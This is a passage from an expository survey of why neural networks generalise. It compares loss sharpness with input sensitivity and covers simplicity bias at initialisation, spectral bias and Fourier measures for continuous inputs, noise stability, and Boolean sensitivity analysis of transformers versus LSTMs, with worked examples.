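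The term Vᵢ accounts for functions with narrow bumps, but MacDonald and colleagues did not measure it or evaluate the bound. They suggest that a rise in Vᵢ explains an exception in their results, where larger batches lowered the Jacobian norm of a ResNet-18 at the highest learning rate but increased its generalisation gap. They may be right, but without measurements of Vᵢ, one could explain almost any mismatch of this kind the same way.

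### Where curvature and sensitivity part ways

MacDonald and colleagues looked for cases in which their assumption breaks down, and found three causes.

As the logits grow, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, regardless of the Jacobian of the logits. A ResNet-18 trained without a penalty on the weights reached a minimum with almost no sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian norm and generalisation gap. With the penalty, it reached a sharper minimum and generalised better.

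The scale of the data also matters, because a layer's derivatives with respect to its weights depend on the size of its input signal. Halving all the inputs of a small network made the Jacobian norm grow more during training but the sharpness grow less.

The Jacobian of the first layer does not appear in the sum. To show the effect, the researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which networks fit eight points, starting from either a rapidly oscillating function or a smooth one. Some networks used ReLU and others a bell-shaped Gaussian activation. The table gives averages over ten runs.

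| Activation and starting function | Jacobian norm | Sharpness | Norm of first-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, oscillating | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
| ReLU, smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |
| Gaussian, oscillating | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |
| Gaussian, smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |

With Gaussian activations, the smoother functions lay in sharper minima, though the runs varied widely, so the difference in sharpness is uncertain. The first-layer inequality allows smooth functions in sharp minima because its bound on the input gradient multiplies the weight gradient by the norm of W₁. Very small first-layer weights can therefore keep the input gradient low even where the loss is sharply curved.

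In the larger experiments too, sensitivity, measured by the Jacobian norm, correlated better with the generalisation gap than sharpness did. MacDonald and colleagues compared label smoothing, data augmentation, training on mixtures of images, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat regions of the loss. All four reduced the Jacobian norm, at least at mild settings, but only sharpness-aware minimisation also reduced sharpness. MacDonald and colleagues measured the generalisation gap in loss instead of accuracy, so differences in the scale of the logits may account for some of the correlation with the Jacobian norm.

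### Penalising sensitivity directly

Adding random noise to the training inputs is a simple way to lower sensitivity. Suppose that each input coordinate receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². For squared loss and small noise, the expected loss on an example with label y is about

(f − y)² + σ² · ‖input gradient‖² + σ² · (f − y) · (sum of the second derivatives).

The last term is zero when the network fits the example. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared slope, so training with noise approximately penalises geometric complexity. Bishop described this equivalence in 1995. Dherin and colleagues suggest that input noise, label noise and the optimiser together limit geometric complexity.

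One can also add the penalty to the loss explicitly. Dherin and colleagues did this for a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In both cases, a stronger penalty lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy. They ran each setting five times on MNIST but only once on CIFAR-10, and the penalty took so much computation that they stopped training on CIFAR-10 before test accuracy had peaked.

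A penalty can also help test why large learning rates improve generalisation. MacDonald and colleagues trained networks at a learning rate of 0.001. Such networks normally generalise worse than networks that start at 0.1. Penalising the input Jacobian reduced both its norm and the generalisation gap, which suggests that a large learning rate helps at least partly by limiting sensitivity.

A large learning rate helps even if it is reduced later, possibly because the large early steps have already kept the Jacobian small. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the stability limit on curvature from 20 to 2,000, so a theory based only on the final rate would predict no lasting benefit.

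### Simplicity before training

A different explanation gives gradient descent a much smaller role. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated two-input networks on a grid and measured the complexity of each function by its average frequency, the average order of the polynomials needed to represent it, and how well a compression program could shorten its list of values. The three measures agreed closely. Multiplying a function by 10 doesn't change its average frequency, so this measure avoids the problem of scale that affects geometric complexity.

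Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations became much more complex as they got deeper or their weights grew. For example, ReLU(10x) is ten times ReLU(x), while sin(10x) oscillates ten times as fast as sin(x). Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity, whereas multiplying internal signals together increased it.

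If simple functions take up most of the weight space, even a search without gradients should usually find one. Suppose two functions fit the training data, and random weights produce one with probability 10⁻⁵ and the other with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Someone who drew random weights until the network fitted the data would get the more common function 100,000 times as often. Mingard, Valle-Perez and their colleagues have argued that stochastic gradient descent also finds functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights. Teney and colleagues cite work by Chiang and colleagues in which networks optimised without gradients generalised as often as those trained by gradient descent.

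The best evidence for the role of architecture comes from a network that has no preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues built one that sums sine waves of fixed frequencies, with random weights giving all frequencies equal strength. According to the supplement to *Neural Redshift*, gradient descent fitted this network perfectly to a sample of the pixels in a photograph, but the network's predictions for the other pixels looked essentially random. ReLU networks trained on the same task filled the gaps with smooth variation. Gradient descent therefore does not produce simple functions in every architecture.

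A bias towards simplicity is useful only if the task is simple in the same sense. Teney and colleagues found that architectures biased towards more complex functions can do better on tasks such as modular addition, where every small change of input changes the answer. They claim more generally that an architecture generalises best when the complexity it is biased towards matches that of the task. This claim is difficult to test precisely because they allow an unknown function to relate the complexity of random networks to that of trained ones.

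Architecture alone cannot explain the experiments by Dherin and colleagues, because changing only the learning rate or batch size changed the geometric complexity of the trained network. Width is another difficulty for this explanation. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks, but among trained networks that fit their data, the wider ones had lower geometric complexity. Only a small fraction of random networks fit a given set of labels, so the average complexity of all random networks need not match the average for that fraction. In the image experiments, the size of the initial weights also affected what ReLU networks learned, although it had made no difference before training. Teney and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation.

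The two camps also interpret the success of full-batch training differently. To Teney and colleagues, the ability of full-batch gradient descent to match stochastic gradient descent suggests that the noise from small batches is not essential. Dherin and colleagues point out that Geiping and colleagues achieved such a match by adding an explicit penalty on the gradient of the loss, similar to the one that ordinary training applies implicitly. That result suggests that the noise can be replaced but that favouring flat regions of the loss still matters. I think the architecture makes insensitive functions easy to find, and the training settings then determine how much more sensitive the network becomes as it fits the data.

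## Fourier analysis for continuous inputs

Geometric complexity is a single number, so two functions can have the same value and still vary in different ways. Fourier analysis splits this number into contributions from slow and fast variation. We can then ask which kind of variation a network learns first, and which kind is associated with good generalisation.

### Sensitivity as energy weighted by frequency

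A Fourier series represents a function as a sum of waves. For a function of one input between 0 and 1 that has the same value at both ends, the waves are sin(2πkx) and cos(2πkx), where the frequency k is the number of complete oscillations between 0 and 1. The energy Eₖ is the average squared value of the part with frequency k, so a single wave of height A has energy A²/2.

The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero. If we square the whole sum and take the average, only the energies remain. This is Parseval's identity:

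average of f² = Σ Eₖ.

The slope of sin(2πkx) is 2πk · cos(2πkx), a wave of the same frequency but 2πk times as high. Its energy is therefore 4π²k² times as large, and Parseval's identity for the slope becomes

average squared slope = 4π² · Σ k²Eₖ.

With several inputs, each wave has a frequency along every coordinate, and k² becomes the sum of the squares of these frequencies. The left side becomes the average squared length of the gradient. For a network with one output and inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, this average is the geometric complexity.

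Because of the factor k², a fast wave with a small amplitude can contribute most of the average squared slope. In the function sin(2πx) + 0.1·sin(40πx), the slow wave has energy 0.5 and the fast wave 0.005, about 1% of the total. The slow wave contributes 4π² · 0.5, or about 19.7, to the average squared slope. The fast wave has frequency 20 and contributes 4π² · 400 · 0.005, or about 79. The fast wave therefore accounts for 80% of the function's geometric complexity, even though it only makes the graph look like a slightly rough sine wave.

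The Poincaré inequality also follows from this formula. A function with different values at the two ends of the interval needs half waves too, and the slowest of these, cos(πx), has frequency 1/2. Every part of the function except the constant therefore adds at least 4π² · 1/4 = π² times its energy to the average squared slope, so the variance is at most 1/π² times the average squared slope.

Dividing the average squared gradient by 4π² times the variance gives the average squared frequency, weighted by energy. Rescaling the logits does not change this ratio, and it is large for narrow bumps, which can memorise random labels with almost no average slope. For 1,000 bumps of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions, the average squared gradient is only about 0.0001, but the variance is about 0.000000015, so the root mean square frequency is about 13. For a useful classifier, it can be as low as 0.5.

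However, if the bumps are added to a gentle wave of variance 1, the average frequency again fails to reveal them. The combined function still fits the random labels, but its average frequency is about 0.5 because nearly all its energy is in the gentle wave. An average over the whole input space therefore cannot rule out memorisation, even after this correction.

### Spectra along lines

For a function of one input, we can compute the energy at each frequency by evaluating the function at evenly spaced points and applying the discrete Fourier transform. With ten points per coordinate, the same method would need 10³⁰⁷² evaluations for a CIFAR-10 classifier. We could estimate any single coefficient by averaging the output times the corresponding wave over random inputs. But there are as many coefficients as grid points, and most are far too small to distinguish from sampling error.

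Along a straight line, however, the function has only one input, the distance travelled. If a wave has frequency k and the line makes an angle θ with the direction in which the wave oscillates, its frequency along the line is k · cos θ. For a random line in 3,072 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/55, so a wave of frequency 55 has a frequency of about 1 along such a line. Measured frequencies are therefore comparable only between lines chosen in the same way.

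In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) blended pairs of validation images, moving from one image to the other in equal steps, usually 50 to 100, and recorded the network's class probabilities at each step. They then used a discrete Fourier transform of these probabilities to calculate the share of the total amplitude above a cutoff frequency. To check the method, they applied it to artificial functions that contained a wave of known frequency, and the share rose with that frequency.

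The transform treats each path as one period of a repeating signal. A path from a cat image to a ship image starts and ends with different probabilities, so the repeated signal has a jump, which contains waves of every frequency. Even a steady change from 0 to 1 would therefore appear to contain high frequencies. The formula does not correct for this, so it overstates the difference between paths that cross classes and paths that stay within one.

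### Noise stability under Gaussian inputs

Another estimator avoids both grids and lines. It applies when the input coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Products of different sine waves don't generally average to zero under this distribution, so Hermite polynomials replace the waves. The first four are

1, x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6.

Each has an average square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. For several inputs, we multiply one such polynomial per coordinate and add up their degrees. If Wⱼ is the energy of all terms of degree j, then the average of f² is ΣWⱼ. The derivative of the polynomial of degree j is √j times the polynomial of degree j − 1, so

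average squared gradient = Σ j · Wⱼ.

For example, x² equals 1 plus √2 times the second-degree polynomial, so W₀ = 1 and W₂ = 2. The formula gives 2 · 2 = 4, which matches the average square of the slope, 2x. The weight is j instead of j² because a fast wave sin(ωx) has most of its energy at degrees near ω².

To measure the spectrum, we draw a random input x and make a noisy copy y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The copy has the same distribution as x, and each of its coordinates has correlation ρ with the original. For a Hermite polynomial of degree j, the expected product of its values at x and y is ρʲ. For two different polynomials, it is zero. The noise stability of f is therefore

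E[f(x) · f(y)] = Σ ρʲWⱼ.

We can estimate the left side by averaging over random pairs, without computing any coefficients. Changing ρ changes the weight of each degree, so measurements at several values of ρ give a profile of the spectrum. The table compares two functions, both with variance 1 and average squared gradient 2.

| Correlation ρ | All energy at degree 2 | 90% at degree 1, 10% at degree 11 |
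|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.450 |

With very little noise, the stability depends almost entirely on the average degree, and the two functions look alike. More noise separates them.

A single measurement already limits the energy at high degrees. Suppose that at correlation ρ the stability is at least 1 − δ times the total energy W. The noise has then removed at most δW:

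Σ (1 − ρʲ) · Wⱼ ≤ δW.

Every term of degree T or higher loses at least the share 1 − ρᵀ of its energy. The terms of degree T and above therefore hold at most the share

δ / (1 − ρᵀ)

of the total. If ρ is 0.9, δ is 0.01 and T is 15, this is 0.01/0.794, or about 1.3%. As ρ approaches 1, the limit becomes the average degree divided by T, which is all that the average squared gradient can tell us about the tail. A large constant part makes any function look stable, so it is best to subtract the function's mean first.

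Real images are not Gaussian, so for an image classifier we can fix a photograph, add Gaussian noise of a chosen size, and treat the output as a function of the noise. The formulas then hold exactly around that photograph, and we can average the results over many photographs. Noise stability is also defined for functions of bits, and researchers have measured it in language models.

### Low frequencies come first

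Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The training set was 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. They called this tendency spectral bias. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still present the result in this form.

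When Rahaman and colleagues added random noise to the trained weights, the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones. This suggests that only a small part of the weight space produces fast waves of the right height.

The shape of ReLU networks partly explains the bias, because a function made of linear pieces joined at kinks has little energy at high frequencies. A triangle wave, for example, has 98.6% of its energy at its lowest frequency. Rahaman and colleagues proved that in d dimensions, the amplitude at frequency k falls like 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction and like 1/k² in the directions perpendicular to the kinks. The amplitude is also at most proportional to the Lipschitz constant times the number of linear pieces. Weights grow only gradually during training, so Rahaman and colleagues argue that the network must learn high frequencies later.

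Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, derived the learning speed at each frequency for a two-layer network of infinite width. They assume that training changes each weight very little, so the output depends almost linearly on these changes. For a ReLU network with one input, the learning speed at frequency ξ is a weighted sum of 1/ξ² and 1/ξ⁴. If the training points are dense, a wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes between 100 and 10,000 times as long to learn.

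For tanh, the speed falls exponentially with ξ/r, where r is the length of a hidden unit's incoming weight vector. When r is 1, doubling the frequency from 1 to 2 reduces one of the two terms by a factor of about 370 million. When r is 20, the factor is only about 5. Large weights therefore remove much of the bias in tanh networks, so the exponential fall need not conflict with the finding by Teney and colleagues that random tanh networks can be very complex. In ReLU networks, large weights change only the mixture of the two terms, and doubling the frequency always reduces the speed by a factor of between 4 and 16.

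*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) uses a more general definition of frequency, which replaces the waves with the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator. Rahaman and colleagues used such functions to examine networks trained on handwritten digits. They added high-frequency noise to the labels of two classes, and the network fitted the true labels after about 200 steps, before it learned the noise.

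A related experiment added noise to the labels in the form of a wave that varied with the length of the input vector. A low-frequency wave harmed performance on clean labels. A high-frequency wave barely affected the best performance reached during training, because the network learned the digits before the wave. With more training it learned the wave too, and performance fell. Spectral bias therefore protects a network from high-frequency label noise only if training stops before the network learns the noise.

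Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted this test to all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and to modern convolutional networks. The networks learned the slowest waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more readily. Dherin and colleagues found lower geometric complexity in very wide networks. The two results are compatible, because a network that can easily learn fast variation may still learn little of it when the labels don't require it.

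### Better classifiers change faster between classes

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured how six CIFAR-10 networks vary along paths between images, using 2,000 paths within classes and 9,000 between classes for each network. More accurate networks had higher frequencies on paths between classes and lower frequencies on paths within a class, so lower frequencies do not always mean better generalisation. The researchers summarise this as higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class.

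The same separation grew with longer training, more training examples or better data augmentation. It also grew with self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an earlier network with the same architecture. Training on blends of images, a method called Mixup, increased the separation when the blending was mild but reduced both the separation and the accuracy when it was strong.

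The result fits the finding by Novak and colleagues that the Jacobian norm is lower near training images and higher between images of different classes. Intuitively, a good classifier should give all cat images nearly the same output and change its output quickly somewhere between cats and ships.

But the scale of the logits could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are two classes. On a path within one class, the logit difference is 4 at both ends and 2 in the middle, so the probability dips from 0.98 to 0.88. On a path between the classes, the difference falls steadily from 4 to −4, and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 55% of the path. If we multiply the logits by 10, the dip within the class almost disappears, and the fall between the classes takes only 5.5% of the path. The network now has lower frequencies within classes and higher frequencies between them, but it predicts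 the same class for every input. More accurate networks are often more confident, so a fair comparison would first have to match their confidence.

On ImageNet, the difference between the two types of path also grew during training. Frequencies between classes rose in all cases. Frequencies within classes fell in some networks, such as ResNets, and rose more slowly than those between classes in others, such as CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. A ResNet-50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images were more varied. The authors suggest that this variety explains why the pattern within classes is less consistent than on CIFAR-10.

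### Frequency of the function and frequency in the image

For image inputs, function frequency describes how quickly the network's output oscillates as the whole image changes. It differs from spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes from one position to the next within an image.

The spatial frequencies that a function of an image responds to can be completely different from the frequencies at which its output oscillates as the image changes. A function that adds up the pixels with alternating signs, like the squares of a chessboard, responds only to the finest spatial patterns, but it is linear, so its output does not oscillate. The sine of 1,000 times the average brightness oscillates very quickly as the brightness changes, but it depends only on the lowest spatial frequency, which is a uniform change of the whole image.

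Sensitivity to spatial frequencies is easy to compute because the Fourier transform runs over the positions in one image instead of the whole input space. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) takes the gradient of the loss with respect to an image, averages it over the three colour channels and applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform. The transform preserves the gradient's length, so each spatial frequency accounts for a share of the squared length. These shares, averaged over 1,000 images, depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They don't measure the total sensitivity.

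Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, explain the influence of the dataset. A convolution multiplies each spatial frequency by its own factor. A penalty on squared weights discourages large factors, so training produces them mainly at the frequencies that are common in the training images. In the simplest linear network with L layers, the penalty on the overall factor v is proportional to |v|^(2/L), so deeper networks are pushed more strongly towards using few frequencies. The proof covers only linear networks, but the sensitivity of nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-10 also followed the spectrum of their training images, including when the researchers had removed the low frequencies.

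Fridovich-Keil and colleagues combined the two kinds of frequency by keeping the function frequency of the label noise fixed and making the noise depend on different spatial patterns. The network learned the noise most readily along patterns of low, but not zero, spatial frequency. This may be because natural images vary most along such patterns, but the researchers could not separate this from the effect of the convolutional architecture.

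In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that when neighbouring input values are strongly correlated, as in images, a network with more energy at high function frequencies has gradients with more energy at high spatial frequencies. They tested this by replacing ReLU with smoothed versions, which should lower the function frequencies. Over ten runs per setting on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two image sizes, more smoothing gave gradients with lower spatial frequencies on average.

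This supports the link only indirectly, because the researchers could not measure the network's own spectrum. The link also cannot hold for every function, since the chessboard function's gradient has the highest possible spatial frequency at every image. Noisy gradients are therefore weak evidence that a particular network has high function frequencies.

### Generalisation bounds that use Fourier norms

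Barron proved in 1993 that a function's spectrum limits how many hidden units a network needs to approximate it. His measure C is the sum of the heights of the waves that make up the function, each multiplied by 2π times its frequency. For sin(2πx) + 0.1·sin(40πx), C is 2π + 4π, or about 18.8. On a ball of radius r, a network with one hidden layer of m sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, can approximate the function with a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/m. The proof writes the function as an average over infinitely many units of limited size. If we draw m of these units at random, their average approaches the function as m grows, and the squared error shrinks like 1/m.

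C is also an upper limit on the slope at every point, because the slope of each wave is at most 2π times its height times its frequency. It is therefore a worst-case measure that reflects even narrow bumps. For a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width w in d dimensions, C is about √d/w, so it grows as the bump narrows.

In 1994 Barron extended the result to the error on new data. For n examples, d inputs and m hidden units, this error is at most of order

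C²/m + (m · d/n) · ln n.

More units improve the approximation but increase the number of parameters to estimate. With the best choice of m, the sum is of order C · √(d ln n / n). For a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the square root is 0.82, so the bound is useless unless C is small. The bound also concerns a network with one hidden layer that fits the data as well as possible under a penalty on complexity, which gradient descent may not find. Since the second term grows with the number of parameters, the bound cannot explain why networks with more parameters than examples generalise.

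Luo and colleagues avoid the parameter count by analysing gradient descent on an infinitely wide network. They prove that their simplified model ends at the function that fits the training data and is closest to the starting function, with distance measured by a frequency-principle norm, or FP-norm. This norm divides the energy at each frequency by the speed at which the network learns that frequency, then sums the results, so energy at slowly learned frequencies adds more to the norm.

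For a ReLU network with one input, if only the 1/ξ² term matters, the FP-norm weights the energy at frequency ξ by ξ². By Parseval's identity, training then minimises the average squared slope, which joins the data points with straight lines. If only the 1/ξ⁴ term matters, training minimises the average squared second derivative, which gives a smooth curve called a cubic spline. In general, the result is a mixture of the two that depends on the initial weights.

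With d inputs, the two weights become ξ^(d+1) and ξ^(d+3), which solves the problem of narrow bumps. A smooth bump of radius r has energy proportional to rᵈ, mostly at frequencies around 1/r, so weighting the energy by ξˢ gives a penalty of about r^(d−s). Geometric complexity has s = 2, so in three or more dimensions its penalty vanishes as the bump narrows. The FP-norm has s of at least d + 1, so its penalty grows at least as fast as 1/r. Minimising the FP-norm therefore avoids narrow bumps when a smoother function fits the data.

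Luo and colleagues use this to bound the generalisation error by a quantity that grows with the FP-norm of the target function, the function that produced the labels. An earlier version of the work, *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2019), applies the bound to parity functions and random labels. Both have a lot of energy at high frequencies, so their FP-norms are large, and the paper concludes that networks should generalise badly on them. Networks do generalise badly on both, but the bound does not prove this, because an upper bound can be large even when the error is small.

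The theorem applies to two-layer networks of infinite width with squared loss and noise-free labels. It omits a term for changes in the first-layer weights, because the term was too complicated to analyse. Luo and colleagues report that the simplified model still predicted the output of wide two-layer networks accurately. The theorem does not cover deep networks of ordinary width, whose hidden layers change substantially during training. Even for a network that satisfies its conditions, nobody can calculate the bound for photographs, because it requires the full spectrum of an unknown function of thousands of inputs.

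### Data on a thin surface

All these norms measure variation over the whole input space, but realistic images probably occupy only a thin, curved surface within it. Suppose all the data have x₂ = 0. The function x₁ + 100x₂ has a gradient of length about 100 at every data point, but it changes by only 1 per unit of distance along the data. Only the slope along the surface matters for new examples from the same source, but an adversary can move inputs off the surface and exploit the slope in other directions.

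A function that varies slowly in the input space can also vary quickly along a curved surface. For example, if the data lie along a road that crosses a valley 20 times, altitude is a linear function of position in space, but it rises and falls 20 times along the road. In general, the frequency along the surface is the frequency in the input space multiplied by the Jacobian of the map that bends the surface into shape.

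Rahaman and colleagues tested this with flower-shaped curves in the plane. They trained a network to learn the same ten waves, with frequencies from 20 to 200, along each curve, and varied the number of petals. With more petals, the network learned the high-frequency waves more easily. This is partly because a curve with 20 petals is more than six times as long as the circle with no petals, so neighbouring peaks of the same wave lie further apart in the plane.

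Spectral bias in the input space may therefore only mildly restrict what a network learns along the data. The network's behaviour away from the data is also partly arbitrary. Two of the networks in these experiments differed only in their random starting weights, and both classified the points on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly. Their outputs differed greatly in the rest of the plane, so their full spectra would differ even though their predictions on the data agreed.

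Straight paths between photographs have the same problem because they leave the surface on which real photographs lie. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a ship looks like a double exposure, and the frequencies measured there may be only weakly related to errors on real photographs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest using a generative network to produce paths of more realistic images.

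## Fourier analysis for binary and token inputs

A function of bits has no slope, so its sensitivity depends on how the output responds to the smallest possible change in the input, which is flipping one bit. For text, the smallest change is replacing one token. Sensitivity is again a sum of energies weighted by a kind of frequency. Much of the research on transformer sensitivity uses this discrete setting.

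### Average sensitivity as energy weighted by degree

Suppose a function takes n bits, each written as +1 or −1, and outputs +1 or −1. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it in a random string changes the output. The sum of all n influences is the average sensitivity, which is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output.

We can find the average sensitivity of the three-bit majority function by counting the flips that change its output. Two of the eight strings are unanimous, and no single flip changes their majority. In each of the other six, flipping either of the two agreeing bits changes the majority. The average sensitivity is therefore 6 · 2/8 = 1.5.

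Fourier analysis gives the same answer. Products of bits take the place of waves, and every function of bits is a weighted sum of such products. For the majority of three,

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, and its energy is its squared coefficient. If we multiply two different products, at least one bit remains unpaired, so the result averages to zero over random strings. The energies therefore add up to the average of f², which is 1 here.

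Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others alone. The output thus changes by twice the sum of the terms that contain bit i. A quarter of the mean squared change is the total energy of these terms, and for outputs of +1 and −1 this is the influence of bit i. When we add up the influences, we count each product once for every bit in it, so

average sensitivity = Σ (degree × squared coefficient).

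The majority of three has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, each with energy ¼. The sum is 3 · ¼ + 3 · ¼ = 1.5, as before.

The same formula works for functions with real outputs, if we define influence as a quarter of the mean squared change. Some common functions differ enormously:

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | For n = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | 0.01 |
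| A single bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about √(2n/π) | 8.0 |
| A coin toss for every string | about n/2 | 50.5 |
| Parity | n | 101 |

Majority is much less sensitive than parity because flipping one bit changes its output only when the vote is nearly tied. Parity is the product of all n bits, so all its Fourier energy is at degree n, the highest possible.

For tokens, we can define the influence of a position as half the expected squared change in the output when the token there is redrawn at random. For bits, this equals the influence defined above, because the redrawn value matches the old one half the time. If the tokens are independent, the function splits into parts that each depend on a particular set of positions. The average sensitivity is again each part's energy times its number of positions, summed over all parts. In real text, neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so the parts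 are no longer orthogonal and the formula no longer holds exactly.

We can easily estimate average sensitivity by repeatedly drawing a random string, flipping a random bit and checking whether the output changes. The estimate is the share of flips that change the output, multiplied by the string length n. With 10,000 trials, the standard error of the share is at most half a percentage point, regardless of n.

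### From low sensitivity to learning

A function with low average sensitivity can't have much energy at high degrees. The weighted sum multiplies the energy of each term of degree k or higher by at least k, so the total energy of these terms is at most the average sensitivity divided by k.

This leads to a learning method with a proven guarantee. The coefficient of a product is the average of the product times the function's output, so we can estimate it by averaging over labelled examples. The method estimates the coefficients of all products up to a chosen degree, adds up the resulting terms and predicts the sign of the sum. If the sign is wrong, the sum differs from the correct label by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the mean squared error. This error is the energy of the omitted terms plus the squared errors of the estimated coefficients.

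For 50 bits and degrees up to 3, there are 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 coefficients. With m examples, each estimate has an expected squared error of at most 1/m, so two million examples bring the total expected squared error from estimation down to at most about 0.01. If the labels are the majority of three of the 50 bits, the method omits no nonzero coefficients, and its expected error rate is at most about 1%, although the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible strings. In general, the number of coefficients up to degree k grows like nᵏ for n bits, and the number of examples needed grows with it.

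The guarantee weakens quickly for less convenient functions. If we know only that the average sensitivity is 1.5, the terms of degree 4 or higher may hold up to 1.5/4 = 0.375 of the energy. To lower this bound to 0.1, we have to include every product of up to 14 bits, which takes about 1.5 trillion coefficients.

Noise stability can give a tighter limit on the energy at high degrees than average sensitivity does. If we flip each bit independently with probability η, a bit and its noisy copy have correlation ρ = 1 − 2η, and the noise stability weights the energy of each degree-k product by ρᵏ, just as with Gaussian inputs. Zhao derives from this that the energy at degree 1/η or higher is at most 2.3 times the probability that the noise changes the output. For the majority of 10,001 bits, noise of 1% changes the output about 6.4% of the time, so at most 15% of the energy is at degree 100 or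 higher. The average sensitivity is about 80, which only limits this share to 80%. For a million bits, the average sensitivity would give no limit, while the limit from noise stability would stay the same.

Such arguments also cover more complicated functions. Zhao describes a result by Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio for functions that output +1 only if a fixed number of weighted votes all pass a threshold. Low-degree learning works for these functions, and the required degree depends on the number of votes and the permitted error but not on the number of bits.

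These theorems assume that the target function, which produces the labels, has low sensitivity or high noise stability. The false theorem about geometric complexity instead concerned any learned function with a low average slope. Low sensitivity in a learned function guarantees little about generalisation, because memorising barely affects an average over bit strings either. Suppose that 1,000 random strings of 40 bits are each labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A function that outputs −1 on the roughly 500 strings labelled −1, and +1 on all others, fits every label. Its average sensitivity is about 0.00000004, and an estimate from 10,000 random strings would almost certainly be 0.

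The guarantee also holds only for uniformly random strings and for this algorithm. Zhao points out that changing the input distribution changes which products are orthogonal, and that the existence of a good low-degree predictor doesn't show that training a network will find one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether transformers tend to learn low-degree functions.

### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

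Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one token at a time and update an internal memory. They first sampled between 75 and 1,000 untrained networks for each configuration, mostly using strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, or from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 10, most transformers had very low average sensitivity. LSTMs were considerably more sensitive, but still less sensitive than a random function. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

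The researchers then trained both architectures on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with coin-toss labels, until the networks made no training errors. They repeated this on 20 datasets, with 100 runs for each architecture. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive. Sensitivity also rose during training on two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment.

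The results on random labels show that the two architectures tend to learn functions of different sensitivity. These results don't show that one generalises better, because both must be wrong on half of all new strings, whatever their sensitivity.

Better evidence on generalisation comes from sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the bits. The parity of 4 bits out of 40, for example, has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with 20 for a random function. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on ten sparse functions after flipping 10% of the labels. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs memorised the wrong labels and did badly on new strings. The ranking reverses on the parity of all the bits. Recurrent networks learn this function easily and apply it correctly to longer strings, whereas transformers persistently struggle with it.

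Vasudeva and colleagues studied the same preference in *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024). According to summaries in later papers, they extended the measure beyond binary inputs and found that transformers learn functions that are robust to input noise.

### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Fairly small neural networks can compute parity. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves an upper limit on the average sensitivity of a network with a given depth and number of units. This limit implies that a three-layer network needs at least roughly the fourth root of n units to compute the parity of n bits, or about ten units for 10,000 bits. The paper also constructs a three-layer network for parity in which the number of connections grows only in proportion to n. Transformers with suitable weights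 can represent parity too, so the difficulty of learning it must lie in finding those weights.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the way an attention layer combines information from all n positions in a weighted average. With fixed weights and bounded inputs, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, whereas computing parity requires the output to change completely after every flip.

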